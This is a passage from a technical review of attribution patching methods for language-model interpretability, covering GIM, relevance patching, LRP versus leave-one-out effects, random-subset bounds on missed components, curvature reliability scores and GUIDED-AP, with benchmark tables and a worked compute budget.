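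Attention self-repair motivates the method, but the softmax rule usually matters least. The researchers tested this by removing input tokens in order of their scores and measuring the average share of the output that disappeared. On yes/no questions in Gemma-2-2B, the full method scored 0.59. Leaving out the softmax rule lowered this to 0.53, leaving out the fixed scale to 0.37, and leaving out the halving to 0.09. For some other models and datasets, the results improved without the softmax rule.

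### GIM on the MIB benchmark

GIM does very well on CPR, the MIB measure of how well a circuit preserves or improves the model's performance. It averaged 2.13 over eleven model-task pairs, compared with 1.56 for EAP-IG and 0.93 for ordinary edge attribution patching. The table compares GIM with scores that treat each edge separately. The second-order results come from Zhang and Wang's paper and the rest from GIM's, so small differences don't mean much.

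| Model and task | Linear edge scores | Exact edge patching | Five second-order steps | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 1.20 | 2.30 | 2.24 | 2.24 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, IOI | 0.26 | 1.21 | 1.76 | 2.02 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, multiple choice | 0.85 | 0.85 | 1.33 | 2.47 |
| Gemma-2-2B, IOI | 1.29 | – | 2.15 | 3.54 |
| Gemma-2-2B, multiple choice | 1.49 | – | 1.97 | 2.52 |
| Gemma-2-2B, science questions | 1.08 | – | 1.94 | 2.36 |

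GIM gets a much higher CPR than exact edge patching on both Qwen tasks, so its CPR isn't evidence of accurate single-edge scores. The benchmark removes many edges at once, which should favour a method that accounts for joint effects.

GIM averaged 0.07 on CMD, which measures how closely circuits match the full model. This was the same as EAP-IG and barely better than the linear scores, which averaged 0.08. Since CMD ignores the sign of a score, GIM's developers suggest that GIM does better on CPR because it distinguishes positive contributions from negative ones.

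### Relevance patching

*RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) takes its rules from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for explaining a network's predictions. That method works backwards from the output, dividing it among the inputs to each layer according to how much they contributed. The rules aim to keep the total the same at every layer, a property called conservation.

The relevance of an activation a is aρ, where ρ is a coefficient that the backward pass computes. RelP (short for relevance patching) uses this coefficient in place of the gradient:

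RelP score = ρ·(a′ − a).

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes the coefficient as an ordinary gradient through a replacement model with the same forward pass but different derivatives. RelP therefore needs two forward passes and one backward pass, the same as attribution patching. The table lists the rules and shows where Jafari and colleagues used them in their comparison with exact patching.

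| Operation | Rule | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | Hold the scale fixed | All |
| Activation function f(z) | Use f(z)/z as the slope | All |
| Linear layer | Use the ordinary gradient | All |
| Product in a gated MLP | Halve the gradient | Qwen2 and Gemma 2 |
| Attention | Hold the attention weights fixed | None |

The activation rule replaces the tangent at z with the line from the origin to (z, f(z)), so it is exact when a neuron's input is set to zero. If a GeLU neuron's input falls from 2 to 0, its output falls by 1.95. RelP predicts that change exactly, while the gradient predicts 2.17.

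The rule helps less when a patch crosses a flat region. In the earlier GeLU example, when the input falls from 2 to −3, the output changes by −1.96, but RelP predicts −4.89 and the gradient predicts −5.43. When the input rises from −3 to 2, the output rises by 1.96, but RelP predicts a rise of only 0.007 and the gradient predicts a change of −0.06. RelP gets the sign right, but either method could miss the neuron.

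### Agreement with exact patching

Jafari and colleagues patched the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs on 100 pairs of IOI prompts. They swapped the two names in the corrupted prompts and used logit difference as the metric. The table gives the correlation between the scores and the exact effects. "AP" is attribution patching.

| Model | MLP, AP | MLP, RelP | Residual, AP | Residual, RelP | Attention, AP | Attention, RelP |
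|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.97 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.51 | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.72 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
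| Gemma-2-2B | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

RelP had the higher correlation in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The exception was attention in GPT-2 small, where both methods did well. The gains were largest for MLP outputs and the residual stream, where linear scores are least accurate. Both methods did much worse on Qwen2-7B, one of only two models in the test with more than a billion parameters, so it isn't clear whether RelP stays accurate in larger models.

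As with the sparse features, these correlations don't measure the size of the errors, and a few large effects can dominate the correlations. In GPT-2 small, much of the improvement for MLP outputs may come from the first MLP layer, where Nanda had found poor linear scores and where RelP's scores were visibly better. Exact patching is also often feasible for whole layers, and we can't tell from these results how well RelP ranks millions of neurons.

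In GPT-2 and Pythia, all of RelP's gains come from the fixed normalization scale and the new activation slope, because Jafari and colleagues left the other derivatives unchanged. The activation rule may matter more, since Baroni and colleagues found no improvement in residual-stream scores after removing normalization from GPT-2 small. Testing each rule separately on the original model would show which one matters more. RelP doesn't correct for saturated queries and keys, because it keeps the ordinary derivative of the attention softmax.

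Jafari and colleagues also used RelP to choose circuits of sparse features in Pythia-70M. On subject–verb agreement, these circuits were about as faithful as those chosen with ten-step integrated gradients. RelP did somewhat better for circuits of neurons, and for circuits of features when the researchers removed the reconstruction errors of the attention and MLP layers.

Some evidence suggests that RelP works for individual neurons too. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) used it to shortlist MLP neurons in Pythia-1B before testing them with real interventions. All 18 neurons in the final circuit ranked in the top 35 by both RelP and integrated gradients, and the two methods agreed on 44 of their top 50. But only shortlisted neurons could enter the circuit, so this doesn't show how many neurons RelP missed.

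The choice of rules matters a lot lower down the list. The same paper compared two ways of scoring neurons that differ in how they credit effects passing through later MLP layers. The two rankings shared 42 of their top 50 neurons but only 356 of their top 1,024.

Neuron circuits can be small when the scores are good enough. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a gradient-based method to find about 100 MLP neurons that could control a model's behaviour on subject–verb agreement. Marks and colleagues had needed about 1,500 neurons to explain half of the performance on that task, though the two groups tested their circuits differently.

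### Relevance rules and leave-one-out effects

The rules for attention are harder to get right. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, compared relevance scores for input tokens with leave-one-out effects, which measure how the output changes when a researcher masks one token. They tested two variants:

- CP-LRP holds the attention weights fixed and sends all the relevance through the value vectors. This is the attention rule that Jafari and colleagues list but didn't use.
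- AttnLRP splits the relevance equally between the attention weights and the values, then propagates the weights' half back through the softmax to the queries and keys. GIM's halving rule comes from this method.

You and colleagues prove that equal splitting violates an axiom called implementation invariance, which requires two networks that compute the same function to get the same scores. Their proof uses the product y = x₁x₂x₃, with inputs of 2, 3 and 4 and an output of 24.

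If a network computes (x₁x₂)x₃, the rule gives 12 to x₃ and 12 to the product x₁x₂, then splits the product's 12 into 6 for x₁ and 6 for x₂. If it computes x₁(x₂x₃), x₁ gets 12 and the other two get 6 each. The scores for x₁ and x₃ swap even though the function is the same.

Setting any one input to zero lowers the output by 24, so all three leave-one-out effects are 24. The ordinary linear score matches each effect exactly because the product is linear in each input when the others stay fixed. The relevance scores are too small by a factor of two or four, but they add up to 24, the effect of removing all three inputs together. Conservation requires this total, so the relevance scores cannot all match the single effects here.

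You et al. also trained two small image classifiers with attention but no softmax, identical except for the order of multiplication. AttnLRP's scores for the two classifiers had a correlation of only 0.79 with each other and almost no correlation with leave-one-out effects. Integrated gradients passed the invariance test perfectly, but its scores had a correlation of −0.37 with leave-one-out effects, so satisfying the invariance axiom doesn't make scores accurate.

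In BERT, an older language model, CP-LRP's scores had a correlation of 0.52 with leave-one-out effects on short movie reviews, and AttnLRP's had 0.22. On longer reviews, the correlations were 0.26 and 0.25. Switching to CP-LRP's rule helped most in the middle and later layers, which suggests that propagating relevance through the softmax causes much of the error in those layers.

However, fixed attention weights don't suit every component. CP-LRP gives queries and keys no relevance, however large their true effects are. A token can still get a reasonable score because it also affects the output through its value vectors.

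The same study shows how cumulative tests can favour inaccurate scores. You et al. removed tokens one after another, once from the most relevant down and once from the least relevant up, and measured the gap between the two results. A larger gap is supposed to mean a better explanation. On the longer reviews, ordering tokens by their exact leave-one-out effects gave the smallest gap, 3.14, compared with 6.36 for AttnLRP and 6.75 for CP-LRP.

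### The conflicting results for GIM

Zhang and Wang found that GIM had a higher top-5 relative error than ordinary attribution patching on 12 of 13 model-task pairs. The table gives the errors for some of these pairs, along with the share of the five most important heads that each method ranked in its top five.

| Model and task | Error, AP | Error, GIM | Overlap, AP | Overlap, GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
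| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1% | 54.7% | 87.6% | 74.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B, IOI | 16.5% | 25.7% | 86.8% | 87.2% |
| Pythia-410M, factual | 68.7% | 75.1% | 31.3% | 29.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual | 51.7% | 77.7% | 47.3% | 29.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual | 53.2% | 71.4% | 46.2% | 24.4% |
| GPT-2 small, Greater-Than | 44.1% | 41.4% | 69.5% | 67.2% |

But in another of their tests, on attention heads in Pythia-410M, GIM lowered the median error from 4.4% to 2.6%. For neurons measured before the activation function, it lowered the error from 35.2% to 31.4%.

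Both results can be true, because the median mainly reflects minor heads. GIM could make the estimates for the five most important heads much worse without changing the median, as long as it improved the estimates for many of the other 379. The two measures also have different denominators, so a small absolute improvement on a minor head can count as a large relative improvement in the median.

The top-5 results are more relevant to someone choosing which heads to verify. GPT-2 small on IOI provides the clearest evidence, because integrated gradients reduced the error there to 3.3%. The large errors on factual completion are harder to interpret, because most of them remained even with integrated gradients.

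Some of the disagreement with single ablations is unavoidable for a method that credits joint effects. If the scores for a group of components add up to the group's joint effect, then

sum of (score − true effect) = joint effect − sum of true effects.

The right-hand side is the interaction between the components. In the two-key example it is −0.938, so scores that add up to the joint effect must exaggerate the keys' separate effects by 0.938 in total. GIM doesn't guarantee that its scores add up this way, but its softmax rule moves them in that direction. Its halving rule can cause further errors even without redundancy.

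Zhang and Wang attribute the conflict to a difference between accuracy for edges and accuracy for components. The difference between joint and separate effects seems more important. Exact patching can measure the separate effect of an edge as well as that of a head, but on two Qwen tasks the exact edge effects produced worse circuits than GIM did. GIM's developers also say that the right score depends on whether the change of interest would affect several attention scores or only one.

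Zhang and Wang may not have tested the full method. They say they followed the public code, but they describe only a change to the softmax derivative that removes the self-repair term. They don't mention the fixed scale or the halving. Their rank correlations are also puzzling. On factual completion in Gemma-2-2B, GIM has the same Kendall's τ as attribution patching, 0.719, and the same values on three other ranking measures, although GIM's top-5 overlap is 18 percentage points lower.

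### The rebuilt version of AtP\*

Zhang and Wang's comparison with AtP\* has a similar problem, because their description of GradDrop doesn't match the original. They say it suppresses gradients from components whose "activation region changes under perturbation". GradDrop as Kramár and colleagues define it blocks the gradient through each layer in turn and averages the absolute scores, whether or not any activation has changed region.

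Zhang and Wang appear to have tested something other than the original GradDrop, because they list AtP\* as needing no more compute than ordinary attribution patching. On Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers, the original GradDrop would take as much compute as 12.5 full backward passes. Their results for AtP\*, which include an error of 33.8% for neurons measured before the activation function, are therefore weak evidence about the original method.

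## How can missed components be found without ablating everything?

After checking the highest-scoring components, a researcher can patch random groups of the others and calculate a statistical limit on the largest effect that the scores missed. Two newer methods use curvature or a small sample of exact patches to examine the errors. They can reduce the average error but are less likely than group patching to reveal an important component whose score is wrongly close to zero.

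### Patching the rest in random groups

Kramár and colleagues offer no guarantee that even AtP\* catches every important component, so they add a test for the components that verification doesn't reach. The steps are:

1. Compute the scores and set aside the top K components for verification. Their examples use K = 1,024.
2. Draw a random subset of the remaining components, including each with probability p, and patch the whole subset in one run.
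3. Repeat this m times and record the change in the metric each time. For a set of prompts, draw a new prompt pair for each run.
4. Estimate each component's effect as

Î(n) = (average change when the subset contains n) − (average change when it doesn't).

If ablating subsets that include a neuron lowers the metric by 0.32 on average, and ablating the other subsets lowers it by 0.30, the neuron's estimated effect is −0.02. Each run provides evidence about every component, because each component is either in the subset or not.

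The estimate is unbiased if effects are additive, with no interactions between components. If components interact in pairs, the expected estimate is

I(n) + p Σ σ(n, n′),

where I(n) is the true effect and σ(n, n′) is the extra change from patching n and n′ together. In the earlier rule M = x + y − xy, the true effect of x is zero but the expected estimate is −p, or −0.01 if each subset contains 1% of the components. Kramár and colleagues used values of 0.01 and 0.03 for p, because larger values consistently did worse in early tests.

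Measured interactions suggest that the bias from any single pair is small. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) reports interactions from −0.004 to −0.503 for 36 pairs of IOI heads in which one head depends on the other. At p = 0.01, the strongest would shift an estimate by 0.005. The bias could still be large for a component that interacts in the same direction with many others.

Random groups also tend not to include the worst cases. Gong and colleagues found that the effects of a random set of eleven heads were approximately additive, unlike those of the eleven name movers and backup heads.

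*Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (2024) also ablates random subsets, but fits a linear regression that predicts the output from the list of ablated components. Each component's coefficient estimates its contribution. The regression can account for the other components ablated in each subset, which reduces noise, but it still treats contributions as additive.

### Bounding the largest miss

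To turn the estimates into a bound, Kramár and colleagues choose a limit θ and test, for each remaining component, the hypothesis that its effect is at least θ in magnitude. They use Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming that the two groups have the same spread:

t = (θ − |ī₊ − ī₋|) / √(s₊²/c₊ + s₋²/c₋).

Here ī₊ is the average over the runs with the component in the subset, s₊ is their standard deviation and c₊ is the number of such runs, while ī₋, s₋ and c₋ are the same quantities for the other runs. A large t is evidence that the effect is smaller than θ. The bound is the smallest θ at which every remaining component passes the test at the chosen confidence level.

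Testing many components doesn't weaken this guarantee, because all of them have to pass. If a component has an effect of θ or more, the procedure can be wrong only if that component's test is wrong, which happens at most 1% of the time at 99% confidence.

If effects are additive, the standard error of each estimate on one prompt pair is roughly

√(Σ I² / m),

where the sum runs over the remaining components. The probability p cancels out, because larger subsets give each component more runs but also add more noise from the others. A small p therefore reduces the bias without making the estimates noisier. The formula also explains why it helps to set aside the top components first, since a single large effect in the pool adds noise to every other estimate.

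With 600,000 components, the bound would be about seven standard errors. If no component had a real effect, the largest estimate would still be about 4.8 standard errors from zero by chance, and testing at 99% confidence adds another 2.3. Halving the bound takes four times as many runs.

In one of Kramár and colleagues' two examples, the test found the largest false negative fairly early. The other example used a set of prompts. It had no large false negative, and the bound kept falling as they added runs. This second test took much less compute than patching 1,024 components on every prompt pair.

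The test also assumes that the results are roughly normally distributed and not skewed. Kramár and colleagues found that this was usually true but suggest that a bootstrap, which resamples the observed results, may be more reliable if extra compute is available.

A tight bound doesn't rule out backup components. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* found that head 2 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small had an effect of 0.05 on IOI, which rose to 0.31 when the name movers were ablated. With p = 0.01, a random subset would contain all three name movers about once in a million runs, and never if verification had already set them aside. The test would correctly show a small effect for this head in the intact model.

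### A reliability score from curvature

Zhang and Wang instead try to predict which scores are wrong before any exact patching. Their reliability score is the size of the quadratic term relative to the linear score:

R = |½δᵀHδ| / |∇M·δ|.

If R is 0.1, curvature at the starting point would change the linear score by 10%, and if R is 1, it would double the score or cancel it. For head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 small, R is 0.230/0.174 = 1.32, well above the suggested threshold of 0.3. The actual error was 3.4 times the linear score, so R correctly indicated a large error but underestimated its size.

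Zhang and Wang prove that R differs from the error relative to the linear score, |E|/|∇M·δ|, by at most αR, where

α = L₃‖δ‖³ / (3|δᵀHδ|).

R is therefore a close guide when the bound on the remainder is much smaller than the quadratic term, but whether it is that small depends on the unknown constant L₃.

Zhang and Wang tested how well R identifies relative errors above 50% in 3,600 heads and neurons of Pythia-410M. A threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of the components. It caught 89% of the large errors (recall), and 36% of the flagged components had large errors (precision). For every 1,000 components, it would catch 144 large errors and miss 18.

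The area under the ROC curve (AUC), which measures how well R separates large errors from the rest across all thresholds, was 0.70. This is surprisingly low, because with the given recall and precision the AUC would be at least 0.75 even if the order within the flagged group were random. If all the figures describe the same sample, components with very high R were less likely to have large errors than those just above the threshold, so R is a poor guide to which flagged components to check first.

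The results also depend on the choice of components. In a separate analysis of Pythia-410M, the same threshold flagged only 7% of components. When Zhang and Wang divided components into quarters by true effect or by the length of the activation gap, the AUC was above 0.97 in all but the lowest quarter. Many of R's mistakes may therefore involve components with tiny effects, where a large relative error matters little.

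### Does flagging save any work?

Zhang and Wang suggest computing R for every component and applying the second-order correction only to those whose R exceeds a threshold. On IOI in GPT-2 small, they report that a threshold of 0.1 kept 97% of the improvement with 28% of the compute.

That saving disappears if a researcher computes R separately for each component, because R requires the quadratic term. Adding this term to the linear score gives the corrected score with no further backward pass, so there is no reason to leave the other components uncorrected.

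Flagging components could still save compute if the flagged ones were then patched exactly or given a multi-step correction. But computing a separate Hessian-vector product for each component takes longer than exact patching, at least on Qwen3-8B, and sharing one product across components would add interactions to R.

Correcting only the flagged components also leaves most of the median error. At a threshold of 0.3, it reduced the median error by 10% in Pythia-410M, 24% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 30% in Gemma-2-2B. Correcting every head in these models reduced it by between 72% and 90%.

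### Saturated regions

The reliability score uses only derivatives at the clean activation. In a flat region, the gradient and the curvature are both tiny, so neither indicates what happens if the patch moves the activation out of that region.

For a single attention weight p whose score margin changes by d, the slope cancels out of the ratio and

R = |d| × |1 − 2p| / 2.

In the running example, p is 0.9975 and the margin falls by 8, from 6 to −2, so R is 3.98. This value correctly flags the key, but the key's corrected score would still be about nine times too small. If the margin rose by 8 instead, R would be the same, even though the weight would rise by only 0.0025. This is because, for a saturated weight, R mainly measures the length of the patch, not whether the patch reaches the steep part of the curve.

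R can miss the problem completely if a component also affects the metric along another path. Suppose an earlier head changes this key and also lowers the metric by 2 through a linear path. As before, the metric changes by 5 for each unit of attention.

| Quantity | Linear path | Path through attention | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True effect | −2.00 | −4.39 | −6.39 |
| Linear score | −2.00 | −0.10 | −2.10 |
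| Quadratic term | 0 | −0.39 | −0.39 |

R is 0.39/2.10 = 0.19, below the threshold, so the score looks reliable even though the true effect is three times as large. R is small because the linear path makes the denominator large and the flat softmax keeps the numerator small.

For an inactive ReLU neuron measured before its activation function, R is zero divided by zero. Zhang and Wang treat R as infinite whenever the linear score is zero, which flags the neuron. But the neuron's correction is also zero, so detecting its effect requires an exact patch or a gradient taken further along the path.

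### Learning from a small exact sample

*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, published in October 2026, introduces GUIDED-AP, which measures some errors exactly and uses them to correct other scores. On a single prompt, the method relies on many components having errors of the same sign. This is common but not universal. In Gemma-2-9B, at least three quarters of the errors in a layer had the same sign in 43% to 51% of cases, depending on the task.

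In the main experiments, GUIDED-AP makes 256 exact measurements for the neurons in one layer:

1. Sort the neurons by the size of their linear scores and divide them into eight equal groups.
2. Patch eight random neurons from each group. These 64 neurons form the pilot sample.
3. Subtract each pilot neuron's linear score from its true effect, and take the median of these errors, c.
4. Patch the 192 neurons with the largest scores outside the pilot.

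The final estimate for neuron i is its true effect if that was measured in step 2 or 4. Otherwise, the estimate is gᵢ + c, where gᵢ is the neuron's linear score.

The median works better than the mean because a few neurons have very large errors. If five pilot errors are 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.40, the median is 0.02 but the mean is 0.096, so adding the mean would overcorrect most neurons. On IOI in Gemma-2-9B, adding the median lowered the average error by 17.3%, while adding the mean lowered it by 5.0%.

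The table shows how much GUIDED-AP reduced the average absolute error compared with spending the same running time on verifying the largest scores.

| Model | Neurons per layer | IOI | Factual completion | Subject–verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 14,336 | 17.4% | 26.2% | 19.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 17,408 | 24.0% | 12.3% | 10.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 25,600 | 17.3% | 17.5% | 13.7% |

The improvement also holds in Qwen3-32B, where 256 measurements cover only 1% of a layer's neurons, although the IOI result for that model comes from just 10 prompts.

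The pilot uses up measurements that could have verified more of the largest scores. The researchers prove that the net gain is

gain = benefit of the best common shift − loss from estimating it − benefit of the lost verifications.

If positive and negative errors balance, the best shift is close to zero, so the pilot measurements are wasted. In Gemma-2-9B, the estimated shift gave 96% to 97% of the best shift's benefit.

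The sample also has to represent the neurons that it corrects, and errors on high-scoring neurons don't reliably predict errors on the rest. When the correction used the median error of the 256 highest-scoring neurons instead of a pilot, the average error on IOI was nearly double that of verification alone.

The fastest way to reach a given accuracy depends on the task. To reach an average error of 1% of the total effect on IOI in Gemma-2-9B, GUIDED-AP took 2.1 seconds per layer, while verification alone took 16.4 seconds and 2,416 exact patches. On subject–verb agreement, verification reached the same target in 0.4 seconds with 32 patches.

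The method can lower average error without finding missed neurons, because adding the same c to every unmeasured score doesn't single out a neuron with an unusually large error. The pilot would have only a 64/14,336 (0.4%) chance of including a particular neuron in Gemma-2-9B. In these tests, both GUIDED-AP and ordinary verification found nearly all of the ten largest effects, which left little room to improve the search.

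### Errors that recur across prompts

With many prompts for the same task, GUIDED-AP can learn a separate correction for each component. A test on the attention heads of Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct used 1,600 exact measurements on 50 calibration prompts for each model and task. GUIDED-AP then added each measured head's average error to its average linear score on 100 new prompts. Heads without measurements kept their original scores.

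On factual completion, adding the learned corrections lowered the error in the estimated average effects by 75% in Qwen3-8B and 79% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with no exact patches on the new prompts. Across all the tasks, using the calibration measurements directly as estimates of the average effects gave 6 to 15 times as much error as adding the corrections.

The correction didn't help on every task. It showed no clear benefit on subject–verb agreement, and it increased the error by 52% on IOI in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The researchers suspect selection bias, because they measured the heads with the largest linear scores on each calibration prompt.

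Suppose a head's true effect is always 1, but its linear score is 1.5 on half the prompts and 0.5 on the other half. The average score is 1, which is correct. If the researchers measure the head only when its score is 1.5, the average measured error (true effect minus score) is −0.5, and adding this to the average score lowers it to 0.5. A correction helps only if it has the same sign as the true average error and is less than twice its size.

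This choice of measurements also limits the search for false negatives. The method never exactly measures a head whose score is small on every prompt, so it can't detect errors in that head's scores. On factual completion, the measurements covered only 13% of the heads in Qwen3-8B and 18% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Measuring a random sample of heads on each prompt would avoid this bias but leave fewer measurements for the heads with large scores.

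The researchers also used past errors to choose which heads to verify on new prompts. They compared this with verifying the heads with the largest scores, using the same total compute. On IOI, with 16 exact patches per prompt, using past errors lowered the error by 12% in Qwen3-8B but raised it by 29% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. These figures assume an analysis of 10,000 prompts. For 100 prompts, verifying the heads with the largest scores was better in every setting.

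### A worked budget

Suppose a researcher wants to find the important neurons in Gemma-2-9B for one IOI prompt pair. The model has 42 layers of 14,336 neurons, or 602,112 in total, counting each neuron once rather than once per position. In the earlier timing, exact patching on an Nvidia L40S took 125 seconds per layer, or about 8.7 milliseconds per neuron. The budget below assumes that every layer takes the same time and that patching a subset takes as long as patching one neuron.

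| Step | Exact runs | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| Linear scores for all neurons | 0 | 12 seconds |
| Verify the 1,024 largest scores | 1,024 | 9 seconds |
| Patch random subsets of the rest, with p = 0.01 | 10,000 | 87 seconds |
| Patch the 256 neurons with the largest subset estimates | 256 | 2 seconds |
| Total | 11,280 | 1 minute 50 seconds |
| Patch every neuron instead | 602,112 | 88 minutes |

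The bound depends on the effects that remain after verification. If their squares add up to 0.25, the standard error after 10,000 runs is √(0.25/10,000) = 0.005, and the 99% bound is about 0.036. A missed neuron with an effect of 0.03 would be six standard errors from zero, so it would almost certainly be among the 256 neurons in the follow-up. This calculation assumes that effects are additive, but each subset contains about 6,000 neurons, and interactions between them could make the bound too low or too high.

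If the researcher needs accurate effect sizes for all the neurons instead, GUIDED-AP would also take just under two minutes, at 2.7 seconds per layer. In the measured layers, it reduced the average error on IOI from 1.47% to 0.95% of the total effect.

Neither method is necessary for attention heads. Gemma-2-9B has only 672, so patching all of them would take about six seconds at the same rate.

### Recommended methods by component

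Kramár and colleagues base their advice on the type of component and the number of prompts.

| Component | One prompt pair | Set of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Queries, keys, values and head outputs | AtP\* | Attribution patching with the QK fix |
| Neurons, after the activation function | AtP\* | Plain attribution patching |
| Whole layers or groups of layers | Exact patching, or the block method if there are too many runs | Exact patching, or subsampling if there are too many runs |

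The random-subset test is recommended when missing a component would be a serious problem. If false negatives matter little, a researcher can skip the test. If inflated scores don't matter either, verification may also be unnecessary.

Zhang and Wang also consider plain attribution patching sufficient for neurons measured after the activation function. For neurons measured before it, they recommend five second-order steps, but measuring after the activation function is simpler. For models with at least 8 billion parameters, they recommend a single second-order step. The measured running times are a good reason to time a batch of exact patches first.
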